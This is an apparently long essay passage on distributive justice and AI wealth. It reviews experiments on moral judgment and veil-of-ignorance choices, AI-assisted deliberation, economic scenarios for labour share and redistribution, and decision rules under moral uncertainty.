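*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a test of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, somebody can save the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. Most people think the push is worse, but how much worse depends on which case they see first. Among participants who saw the side track first, 24% gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first.

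Philosophers were swayed about as much as everyone else. The effect was no smaller among those who knew these cases well, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a settled opinion. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when the side track came first and 56% when it came second. That comparison included only 99 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they don't suggest that specialising helps.

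Wording mattered even more. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 lives saved. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% did when the same options were described by how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

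Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds rather than 49 on the first boxcar case, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much. The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still expect some level of expertise to protect against these effects, though they have yet to find it.

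Order effects are a problem for reflective equilibrium, which uses judgements about cases to correct principles. If the order of the cases changes people's judgements, it could also change the principles they build on them. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% did after seeing them in the other. The doctrine treats killing someone as a means of saving others as worse than killing someone as a side effect. In a 2015 study, the order made almost no difference to philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine, but their opinion of another principle, about harming people face to face, depended on which version of a story about a boxcar they had read.

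However, considering a runaway boxcar for two minutes is very different from how people reason about taxes. A philosopher who writes about AI dividends spends months on the argument, and colleagues criticise it. The 2020 survey also suggests that the boxcar cases may be unusually prone to order effects. Its organisers found the same order effect for those cases, but after allowing for the number of comparisons, they found none in nine other pairs of related questions, such as one on moral theory paired with one on the boxcar. Daily Nous reports that later work has confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings, but that does not show how far the problem extends beyond such puzzles.

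The experiments show that training protects less against irrelevant details than Lohmar's argument suggests. Restating the policy would be a sensible way to check any verdict on AI profits. For example, a levy that gives the public half of a company is the same as one that lets the owners keep half, so a philosopher who approves of only one needs to think further.

### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

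Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to argue that they would choose whatever gave the group the highest total well-being. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) took this disagreement as a sign that one person reasoning alone cannot predict what a varied group would agree on. To find out, they ran 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

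The students first read about four principles, took a test on them and, in most versions, practised choosing between them for small sums of money. In one exercise they compared four possible societies, each with five income classes. The table gives the yearly household income in each class, in thousands of dollars.

| Society | Poorest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
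| 1 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

The four principles can lead to four different societies. If the five classes are the same size, the societies' average incomes are, in order, $21,600, $20,000, $21,200 and $18,200. Someone who wants the highest average, as Harsanyi's argument suggests, would choose the first. Someone who wants the highest average with a gap of no more than $15,000 between richest and poorest would choose the second, and someone who wants the highest average with at least $14,000 for everybody would choose the third. Someone who follows the difference principle would choose the fourth, where the poorest get $15,000.

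In all but ten of the experiments, the group then discussed which principle should govern its own pay, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. Nobody knew which income class they would end up in. If the group agreed unanimously, the experimenters paid its members according to the principle they chose. If not, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that had to decide unanimously, all 76 that could talk for as long as they liked reached agreement. The other seven, all in Poland, failed to agree when the organisers mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% wanted a guaranteed minimum income with no limit on what anyone could earn above it. Ten wanted the highest average income with no guarantee, and one chose the difference principle.

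The transcripts suggest that people were balancing competing concerns. Many didn't want anyone to go hungry, but many also thought that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work, or that people who study and contribute more should earn more. One participant said, "Welfare is not justice," while arguing with someone who thought a civilised society could afford to support a tenth of its people.

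Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that such agreement is some evidence of what is fair, provided that the students really were impartial. So they checked whether the students were too alike or were just voting according to their backgrounds. Polish and North American students differed in their finances, ambitions and attitudes to risk, but under the same basic conditions nine of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a guaranteed minimum.

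This is the best evidence that discussion can produce agreement about distribution, but the agreement was limited because the groups differed on how high the minimum should be. The average minimum was between $10,000 and $11,300 at each of the three North American universities and almost $20,000 in Warsaw. The figures also varied a good deal within Maryland. The argument over an AI dividend is largely about such figures, since two countries could both promise everyone "enough" while one paid twice as much as the other.

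The set-up also encouraged agreement. The students would lose control of their pay if they failed to agree, and one person could keep everyone talking when the others wanted to go home. A legislature has no such pressure to be unanimous. A person behind the veil who asks for a minimum may also be thinking less about justice than about insurance. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compares a guaranteed minimum with insuring a house against fire. Most people dislike the risk of ruin, so most will buy the insurance. Even if everyone buys it, this shows that the rich owe it to the poor only if justice requires what people would choose from behind the veil, a premise that Rawls accepted and Nozick did not.

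### Whether people keep to the principle when they pay for it

Agreement behind a veil would be of little use if it didn't last once people learned who was paying. To test this, Frohlich and Oppenheimer made the students work for their pay in 28 of the 98 experiments. The students corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and the pay for each correction rose steeply for those who found many. The experimenters then taxed people who had earned more than the minimum, gave the money to those who had earned less, and repeated the whole exercise twice.

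Support for the guaranteed minimum hardly changed. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before they started work and 66 did after three rounds of tax. Those who had paid tax were at least as satisfied with the principle as those who had received money. There was no sign that people who had earned their money came to resent a rule they had accepted earlier, which some opponents of redistribution predict.

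In ten of the groups the experimenters imposed the guaranteed minimum without discussion. These students were less confident in their ranking of the principles. They corrected 5.7 mistakes on average in the first round and 6.0 in the last, while students who had chosen their own rule went from 5.8 to 7.0. This gives some support to letting people choose their own rule, but the gap in the last round fell just short of statistical significance. The difference is also evidence about motivation, since people may work harder under a rule they have chosen even if it is a bad one.

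The students were dividing a few dollars over an afternoon, far less than is at stake in sharing the gains from AI. In a separate experiment, Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian's *When merit breeds luck (or not)* found that self-interest was the main driver of choices about redistribution when people had their own money at stake. The founders of AI companies and the people whose jobs are at risk already know roughly where they stand, so they may now oppose a principle they would have accepted without knowing their position.

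### The answer depends on the menu

Later experiments with a veil have not always reproduced the result. *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* reports online survey experiments in which ordinary people supported the difference principle, but not for Rawls's reasons or Harsanyi's. How much they feared losses and how lucky they considered themselves helped to explain their choices. This is an odd sort of agreement with Rawls, who wanted the veil to remove the influence of luck.

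Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the veil to choose a principle for an AI system. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), participants harvested in groups, and each was randomly given one of four fields, some rich and others with little chance of a good harvest. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off members or help wherever it would most increase the group's total harvest. Some participants chose between these principles before they knew their field, and others afterwards. Those who chose before knowing more often told the AI to help the worst off, and they tended to stand by that choice after they learned which field they had.

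Weidinger's participants had only two options, so their choices give little support to Rawls against Frohlich and Oppenheimer, whose students almost never gave absolute priority to the worst off. They could not choose a guaranteed minimum with freedom to earn above it, the most popular choice in *Choosing Justice*, so those who wanted to protect the poorest had only one way to do it. Whoever writes the options for a public consultation on AI wealth will influence the answers in the same way. Citizens who can choose only between an equal dividend and no dividend may appear to agree on an equal dividend.

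The veil of ignorance can be of practical use even if it doesn't show which principles are true. Someone designing an AI assistant for a hospital, for example, could ask staff and patients which principle they would want it to follow if they didn't know who would be sick. Their answers would be less self-serving than if they answered with their own roles in mind.

### Less selfish and further apart

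The most troubling result for people who hope that reflection leads to agreement comes from an economics laboratory. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, started from the idea that some people care most about equality and others about efficiency, meaning the largest possible total. Everyone is also somewhat selfish, which can hide this difference. Asking themselves what is right should make people less selfish, but it should also move them towards different ideals.

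Kurschilgen tested this by asking some participants, but not others, to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they chose. Some also learned what their peers had chosen, which might have brought their choices closer together. *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, a summary from his university, UniDistance, reports that reflection made choices less selfish and more polarised, as predicted. Knowing what others had chosen did not reduce the polarisation.

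This helps to explain why the other studies seem to conflict. People disagree about fair shares partly because they want more for themselves and partly because they have different ideals, and reflection seems to be quite good at weakening the selfish part. The disagreement that remains is arguably an improvement, though it may look worse because principles can be harder to bargain over than money. A shareholder who used to oppose an AI levy to protect her savings may now oppose it on principle, but she now has something to discuss with people who disagree with her about equality and efficiency. An argument about justice would not have moved her when she simply wanted the money.

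Views of fairness also differ between countries. In an experiment that the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden published in 2020, Americans and Norwegians decided whether to redistribute real earnings between pairs of workers. The Americans accepted more inequality. Both groups cared about equally about efficiency, and the gap came from their different views of what was fair. If Kurschilgen's result applies here too, asking everyone to think carefully might leave Americans and Norwegians further apart on how to share the gains from AI. Nobody has shown that it would, and people's ideals might change over years in ways that a short laboratory session can't reveal.

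### Talking it over

Thinking alone may be the wrong kind of reflection. Habermas wanted people to reason with one another, and *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* (Ferreira et al.) compares the two. After a ten-minute, non-binding written discussion of a choice about distribution, participants preferred more equal divisions than before, and the shift was larger than when people deliberated individually.

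Ferreira et al. think the shift happened mainly because participants had come to see themselves as members of a group. This seems to explain most of the change among people who stood to lose money from a more equal division. Persuasion and comparison with others seem to explain the change among people whose own pay didn't depend on the result.

A democracy needs some fellow feeling, but Habermas wanted people to be moved only by the better argument, not by a sense of belonging. A sense of belonging also extends only so far. Americans who met for several weekends in a citizens' assembly might well become more generous to poor Americans but no more generous to a farmer in Malawi, whom none of them had met. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to include people from several countries if the question is how to share the gains with the whole world.

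The same experiment does not show how long the change lasts. Ten minutes of typing with strangers may produce a mood that passes within a week. People can also move towards equality without moving towards agreement, since everyone could become more egalitarian by the same amount and still disagree as much as before.

### When an AI drafts the agreement

Citizens' assemblies are small because thousands of people cannot hold one conversation. AI might help by reading what everyone has written and finding where they agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model then drafted a statement for each group and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups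 were less divided afterwards.

Even when everyone endorses a statement, they may agree only in the abstract, as Sunstein described. A supporter of the Windfall Clause and a supporter of Sanders' fund could both sign "The gains from AI should benefit all of society". A better test would be whether people who had used the system moved closer to agreement on how large a payment should be and who should get it.

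The software may also find agreement where none exists. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that today's tools tend to smooth over disagreement and lose uncommon views. Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 comments on health care. Some people want money for rural clinics and others for city hospitals, but the summary reports broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". The mistake is hard to catch because nobody has time to read all the comments. The summary may also adopt the framing of whichever language most people wrote in.

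A consultation on AI wealth would be open to the same errors. If 10,000 Americans sent in their opinions and 200 of them argued that the money belonged to the whole world, a tool that looked for common themes might group those 200 under "fairness" and leave out their specific claim. The minority might be mistaken, or later generations might think it was right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would want the legislators to hear its view.

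Weinberg still thinks the technology could improve democracy. It can translate, explain technical documents in plain language and let people who cannot travel to a meeting take part. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long answers from residents about a disputed piece of land, which its staff could not have done by hand. Weinberg thinks the obstacle is that public bodies lack the staff and rules to check what the software does, and that a few private companies control most of it.

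Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their comments, so they can object to mistakes. Independent testers should also check whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting opinions as well as human readers do, and governments should refuse to use one that doesn't. Testers could easily design a version of this for the Habermas Machine. They could give it opinions from a group that is evenly and sincerely split over whether an AI dividend should cross borders, then check whether its statement reports the split.

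## How much of the dispute is about economic facts

Two senators could agree completely about justice and still vote differently on an AI dividend. Suppose both believe justice requires only that nobody end up poorer because of AI. One expects wages to collapse, so she wants a large dividend. The other expects wages to keep rising and opposes the dividend because he thinks there will be no losses to compensate. More reflection on fairness would not settle their disagreement, which is about the economy.

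### The break-even labour share

A collapse in the labour share would not necessarily make workers worse off, as the economist Alex Tabarrok shows in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). Total labour income is output multiplied by the labour share, so a smaller share of a much larger economy can be more money.

His baseline is an economy without AI in which output per person grows by 2% a year and workers receive 60% of it. If output grows at a rate *g* with AI, workers as a group are no worse off after ten years as long as their share is at least

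0.60 × (1.02 / (1 + *g*))^10.

At 5% growth, output after a decade is about 34% larger than it would have been without AI, and the break-even share is about 45%. At 10% growth, output is more than twice as large, and the break-even share is 28%.

Tabarrok applies this to three views of the future, including a pessimistic one that follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI will profitably replace few workers, and a techno-optimistic one that follows Amodei.

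| View | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Break-even share | Transfer needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | about 59% | 2.7% |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | about 49% | None |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 22.9% | about 28% | 5.3% |

In the techno-optimist's economy, compensating workers requires the largest transfer, but it is also the easiest to pay for. Owners could restore workers' income by giving up about 9% of what AI had added to their own, compared with more than 70% in the pessimist's economy. So people who only want workers compensated should perhaps worry most about AI producing smaller gains than expected.

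Tabarrok adds that the government could deliver some of the compensation as a tax cut. American payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, and a consumption tax that also covered spending by the wealthy could replace them. He recognises that cutting payroll taxes would not help people without a wage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) add that revenue from taxes on wages may shrink just when redistribution is most needed.

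### The same AI with different results

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030 in three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. It defines "cognitive" workers as those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of the workforce.

| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
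|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay of cognitive workers | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Income of capital owners | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter, from about 0.60 to 0.45, and GDP rises by about a third. Workers together earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60.

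However, this balance depends on how easily companies can add capital, such as chips and data centres. Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with equally capable AI but different assumptions about capital. If higher returns bring only a little more capital, GDP rises by 21%, the labour share falls to 41%, and total labour income ends up about 17% lower than without AI. If companies can add as much capital as they want without driving up its cost, GDP rises by 43%, the labour share is 49%, and labour income ends up about 17% higher. People who study power grids and chip factories may be able to say which is more likely, but moral philosophers can't.

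AI could also replace many workers without being much better at the work. In one such case, AI raises GDP in 2030 by 7.2% but lowers labour income by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would then take 84% of what AI had added to the economy.

### Who loses when the total holds steady

The total holds steady in the extreme scenario only because large gains and losses cancel out. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and there are 21.5% fewer cognitive jobs than in 2026. Workers in all other occupations, such as electricians and carers, earn about a third more because employers are competing for them, but their higher wages don't help an accountant who has lost her job.

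Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. That is roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and health programmes for older people. The estimate is for cognitive workers as a group, and some individuals would lose far more than the average. The model assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job in another field immediately earns the full wage there.

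Past experience suggests that losing a job can do lasting harm. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reviews what happened to people whose jobs disappeared. Ten years after American telephone companies installed mechanical switches, their former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. Men who lost long-held jobs were much more likely to die in the following year, and researchers could still detect a difference in mortality two decades later.

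In a reply, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok argues that the 9% figure makes the problem look too hard. As accountants retire, young people can choose nursing instead of accounting, so the workforce can shift without anyone becoming unemployed. He concedes that this would do little by 2030 but thinks it would matter over ten years. He is probably right about the workforce as a whole, but such a shift may not help the people who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues report that American areas hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s eventually regained jobs, but new people took almost all of them, and few of those who had lost their jobs found work again.

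Tabarrok also shows that governments can raise compensation quickly. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid roughly 5% of GDP to slaveowners when it abolished slavery. The British example shows the limits of an economic answer, because the government could afford compensation but gave none to the people who had been enslaved.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* makes a related criticism, arguing that economists set themselves too easy a goal if they say only that progress *can* make everybody better off, and that they should also explain how to bring this about. The paper argues that new technology generally needs redistribution to become a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

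### How the goal changes the tax

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, describe an economy in which some workers' wages fall while GDP grows. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators, have to compete with its price, so they earn less as it becomes more productive. The wages of engineers who build AI rise faster than GDP, while those of other workers, such as teachers, keep pace with it. Retraining translators as engineers would let more people earn the higher wage, but in this model it would not narrow the gap between the two wages.

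The simplest case of the model has equal numbers of replaceable workers and builders. Only the builders make AI, and the two groups matter equally in producing everything else. The table shows what the model implies as AI improves, assuming that workers and builders each earn $50,000 when AI first becomes good enough to compete.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Tax on builders that restores the other worker to $50,000 | Tax on builders that equalises incomes |
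|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | $16,700 | $150,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% |

If the goal is only to prevent losses, the tax rises at first and then falls, because the builders' wages grow faster than the cost of compensation. If the goal is for both groups to gain equally, the tax keeps rising. Once AI was productive enough, two governments with the same forecast would therefore choose opposite policies, and one would lower the tax while the other raised it, only because their moral goals differed. The model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work, so the real cost of the second goal could be higher.

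### If machines can do everything

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares three stages. In the first, AI is a tool that people use, and in the second, it does some essential tasks alone but still needs people for others. In both, inequality rises temporarily, then falls back towards its earlier level, because human work remains scarce and employers have to pay for it. In the third stage, AI can do every essential task, so the labour share falls towards zero and income goes to whoever owns the physical capital, such as computers and robots.

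In that economy, income inequality would come to resemble wealth inequality. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Tabarrok's arithmetic still holds, but if the labour share fell to 1%, output would have to be sixty times what it would have been without AI for workers to break even.

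Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient AI investors owning more and more. They extend Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute heavily. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* replies that labour's share would vanish only under extreme assumptions. Either humans would have to lose their comparative advantage in every task, or capital would have to keep accumulating much faster than labour. The second requires the return on capital to stay high enough that people keep saving however much capital they already have. This dispute is about what machines will be able to do and how much people will save, so a Rawlsian could take either side.

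The model of Growiec and colleagues also covers countries that use AI but don't own it. The profits then go abroad, so inequality within a country such as Malawi might look moderate while its people received little of the gain.

### What forecasters disagree about

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios in which GDP grows by 18% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested whether most of this gap comes from different guesses about how capable AI will become. They asked economists to forecast AI progress and the economy, and to give forecasts that assumed very rapid progress.

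Economists forecasting growth in 2030 disagreed mostly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, which accounted for about 16% of the total variation in their forecasts. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounted for 0.3%, and most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Better tests of AI would therefore resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

The economists' typical forecasts were fairly moderate. They expected the labour share to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% if AI advanced rapidly and GDP grew by 3.5% a year. (Tabarrok's 60% comes from a different measure of the labour share.) With 3.5% growth instead of 2% until 2050, the break-even share would be just under 40%, so workers as a group would come out ahead. But the economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71%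 in 2023. The same forecast could therefore reassure someone who cares about compensation and alarm someone who cares about equality.

Agreeing on the forecasts would not make people agree on policy either. Economists predicted that a federal job guarantee would bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies in the survey, yet only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public.

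The facts also depend partly on what people decide. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, as saying that they are "not predetermined". A government that makes it easier to build power stations may raise wages, if the assumptions about capital are right. So people cannot simply finish forecasting before they make moral choices, because some of those choices will change the forecast.

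### Which arguments need which facts

The moral arguments for sharing differ greatly in how much they depend on these forecasts. Compensation applies only if AI causes some people losses, sufficiency only if some people fall below a minimum, and equality only if some people have more than others. Non-domination, the principle that nobody should have to live at the mercy of someone more powerful, applies only if a few people hold control. The argument from contribution, that the public helped to make AI possible, depends on none of these conditions.

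| Argument | Everyone's income rises in proportion | Workers' total holds steady but some lose | Workers lose as a group and growth is slow | Full automation with few owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | No case | Displaced workers have a claim | Most workers have a claim, but the gains are small | Anyone whose lost wages nothing has replaced has a claim |
| Sufficiency | Only people already below the floor | Also displaced people without savings or support | Probably more people | Anyone with neither capital nor support |
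| Equality | Little new, since relative gaps stay the same | Strong, since owners pull far ahead | Strong, since owners gain while workers lose | Very strong |
| Non-domination | Only if a few people control AI | Stronger if capital has few owners | Only if a few people control AI | Very strong |
| Contribution | Applies | Applies | Applies, though there is little to share | Applies |

The first senator's case for a dividend fails in the first column. If she based it on the public's contribution instead, she would not need to know whether AI will destroy jobs. She would still need forecasts to decide how large the dividend could be, and a critic might say that in the first column, higher wages and better services had already given the public its return.

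If sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough, applies worldwide, it supports sharing whatever happens to American wages, because extreme poverty is already so common. Within a rich country, people can agree on the forecast and still dispute what counts as enough. Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI raises all incomes from work and capital by the same proportion. American law raises the pensions of people who have already retired in line with prices, not wages, so these pensions would keep their purchasing power but fall further behind workers' incomes. Some people would accept this because the pension still provides the same minimum. Others would want to raise the pension because they think need is relative to what other people have.

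Arguments from equality and from non-domination depend on the same forecasts about ownership, but someone worried about domination would focus more on who owns the robots than on how much each household receives.

People who want a dividend because they expect AI to take people's jobs can use the table to see how much their view depends on economic forecasts. If they would still want a dividend under the conditions in the first column, evidence that unemployment will stay low should not change their minds. If they would not, they should want to know much more about chips, savings rates and how quickly accountants find other work.

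## How to choose a policy while the moral theories still disagree

A senator could have accurate forecasts, study philosophy for years, and still not know which theory of justice is correct when she has to vote on the AI dividend. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for making such choices, and most are precise enough to apply to numerical examples.

### Not knowing who gains more from money

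Suppose first that a policymaker is a utilitarian with no doubts about moral theory. Her only problem is that she can't tell who would benefit most from an extra dollar. The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that she should then divide income equally.

Imagine that she has 100 to divide between two people. From an income of *x*, one of them gets √*x* units of well-being and the other gets 2√*x*, but she doesn't know which is which. If each gets 50, the total is

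√50 + 2√50 = 21.2,

whoever is who. If she gives one person 80 and the other 20, the total is 22.4 when the 80 goes to the person who gains more from money, and 17.9 when it goes to the other. With even odds, that averages 20.1. The example is generous to inequality, since 80/20 is the best possible division if she guesses correctly. Equal division still wins because each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so a wrong guess costs nearly three times as much as a right guess gains. A little knowledge would change the answer. If she thought there was a 60% chance that the first person gained more, the best division would be about 57 to 43.

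Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, admired the proof because it seemed to work even though nobody can directly compare two people's satisfactions. Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, listed five assumptions behind it, including that such comparisons are meaningful. These remarks are compatible because the senator never has to make the comparison, but there must still be a fact about who gains more, even if she doesn't know it.

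Friedman, later a prominent advocate of free markets, also thought Lerner had been careless in treating ignorance as if it meant even odds. He repaired the proof by assuming instead that people's incomes are unrelated to their capacity to enjoy them. If people are grouped by this capacity, every group then has the same average income. Within a group, moving a dollar from a richer member to a poorer one raises total well-being, so each group should divide its income equally. Since the averages match, everyone ends up with the same income. But the assumption can fail. Someone who needs an expensive wheelchair to leave the house may earn less than other people and gain more from an extra dollar, which is a reason to give her more than an equal share.

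Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, extended the result. Equal division is also best if the senator is not a utilitarian but dislikes inequality in well-being itself. She doesn't need probabilities either, because as long as either person might be the one who gains more, equal division guarantees the highest minimum, which in the example is 21.2 instead of 17.9.

Friedman's main criticism was that Lerner's argument makes equality depend on ignorance. Suppose we could measure how efficiently people turn income into satisfaction, and found a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that each should have ten thousand times the income of the next person. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, and concluded that equality was the more fundamental goal and that maximising satisfaction was the doubtful one. The objection is less fanciful now that some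 philosophers think conscious AI systems might one day get far more happiness from resources than people do. A senator who would still want people to have a decent share in that case has a reason other than Lerner's argument.

Lerner also assumed that the total to be divided is fixed, though he knew it isn't. Suppose that equal division in the example shrinks the total from 100 to 90. Each person then gets 45, and the expected well-being is 3√45, or 20.1, the same as under the 80/20 split of 100. So the senator should accept a loss of up to a tenth of the total to replace that split with an equal one. Friedman suggested that training people or taxing inheritances might discourage production less than moving income after people have earned it, so supporters of predistribution can cite him on efficiency.

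### Scoring policies under several theories

None of this would persuade a follower of Nozick, who doesn't think well-being settles who owns AI profits. If the senator suspects that Nozick may be right, she needs a rule for uncertainty about morality itself. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) proposes treating this like uncertainty about facts. For each policy, she estimates its choiceworthiness under each theory, meaning how strongly the theory favours it. She then averages these estimates, weighting each by her credence, or degree of confidence, in the theory.

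Suppose someone's credence is 0.4 in entitlement, 0.3 in sufficiency and 0.3 in equality. She is choosing between no transfer, a guaranteed floor for everyone, and taxes that make incomes fully equal. She scores each policy out of ten under each theory.

| Policy | Entitlement (0.4) | Sufficiency (0.3) | Equality (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Guaranteed floor | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 |
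| Full equalising | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5.4 |

The floor wins, although it is the best policy under only one of the three theories.

A simpler rule, which some philosophers defend, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Here that is entitlement, so the senator would choose no transfer, despite thinking it 60% likely that no transfer is the worst of the three policies. MacAskill and colleagues also object that the result of this favourite-theory rule can depend on how finely theories are divided. Suppose the senator notices that followers of Nozick disagree about how strictly to read the Lockean proviso, and she divides her 0.4 equally between two readings. Neither reading is now her favourite theory, so under the rule she would follow sufficiency or equality instead and change her vote, even though both readings give the three policies the same scores as before.

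Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that she should count two versions as one theory if she is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This creates a new difficulty for a woman who is almost sure of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but who can't decide how much more. She gives 1% of her credence to each of 98 slightly different versions and 2% to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is now her favourite theory, so under the rule she has to act on it even though she thinks it is almost certainly false.

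She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, no matter how she counts the theories. For the senator, that option is still no transfer. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule ignores how badly wrong an option might be. They describe Susan, who can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it, and who doesn't know whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong whichever view is correct, while giving it all to one patient has an even chance of being gravely wrong. Susan should split it, even though she knows this isn't right under any theory she takes seriously.

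We can give probabilities to moral claims even though they are presumably true or false by necessity. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed by necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a seven. People also can't always tell whether they are unsure about empirical facts or about morality. The senator may be unsure whether a displaced translator has a claim to compensation without knowing whether her doubt is about the job market or about justice, and it would be strange if she had to find out before she could vote.

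Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral ignorance excuses anyone. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty does not excuse a person who reached it by blind faith, but they would not blame someone who had considered all the evidence and arguments she could find. Their rule therefore depends on how a person arrived at her credences. A senator who owns AI shares should ask whether her credence in entitlement would still be 0.4 if she sold them.

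### Whether the theories share a scale

The expected scores are meaningful only if a point under entitlement is worth as much as a point under equality. If the senator multiplies the entitlement scores by a number *k*, the expected score of making no transfer becomes 4*k*, and the score of the floor becomes 2.4*k* + 4.8. When *k* is more than 3, making no transfer scores highest. A follower of Nozick could well say that taking people's property is much worse than leaving incomes unequal, and the senator would need a way to decide whether her scores should reflect that.

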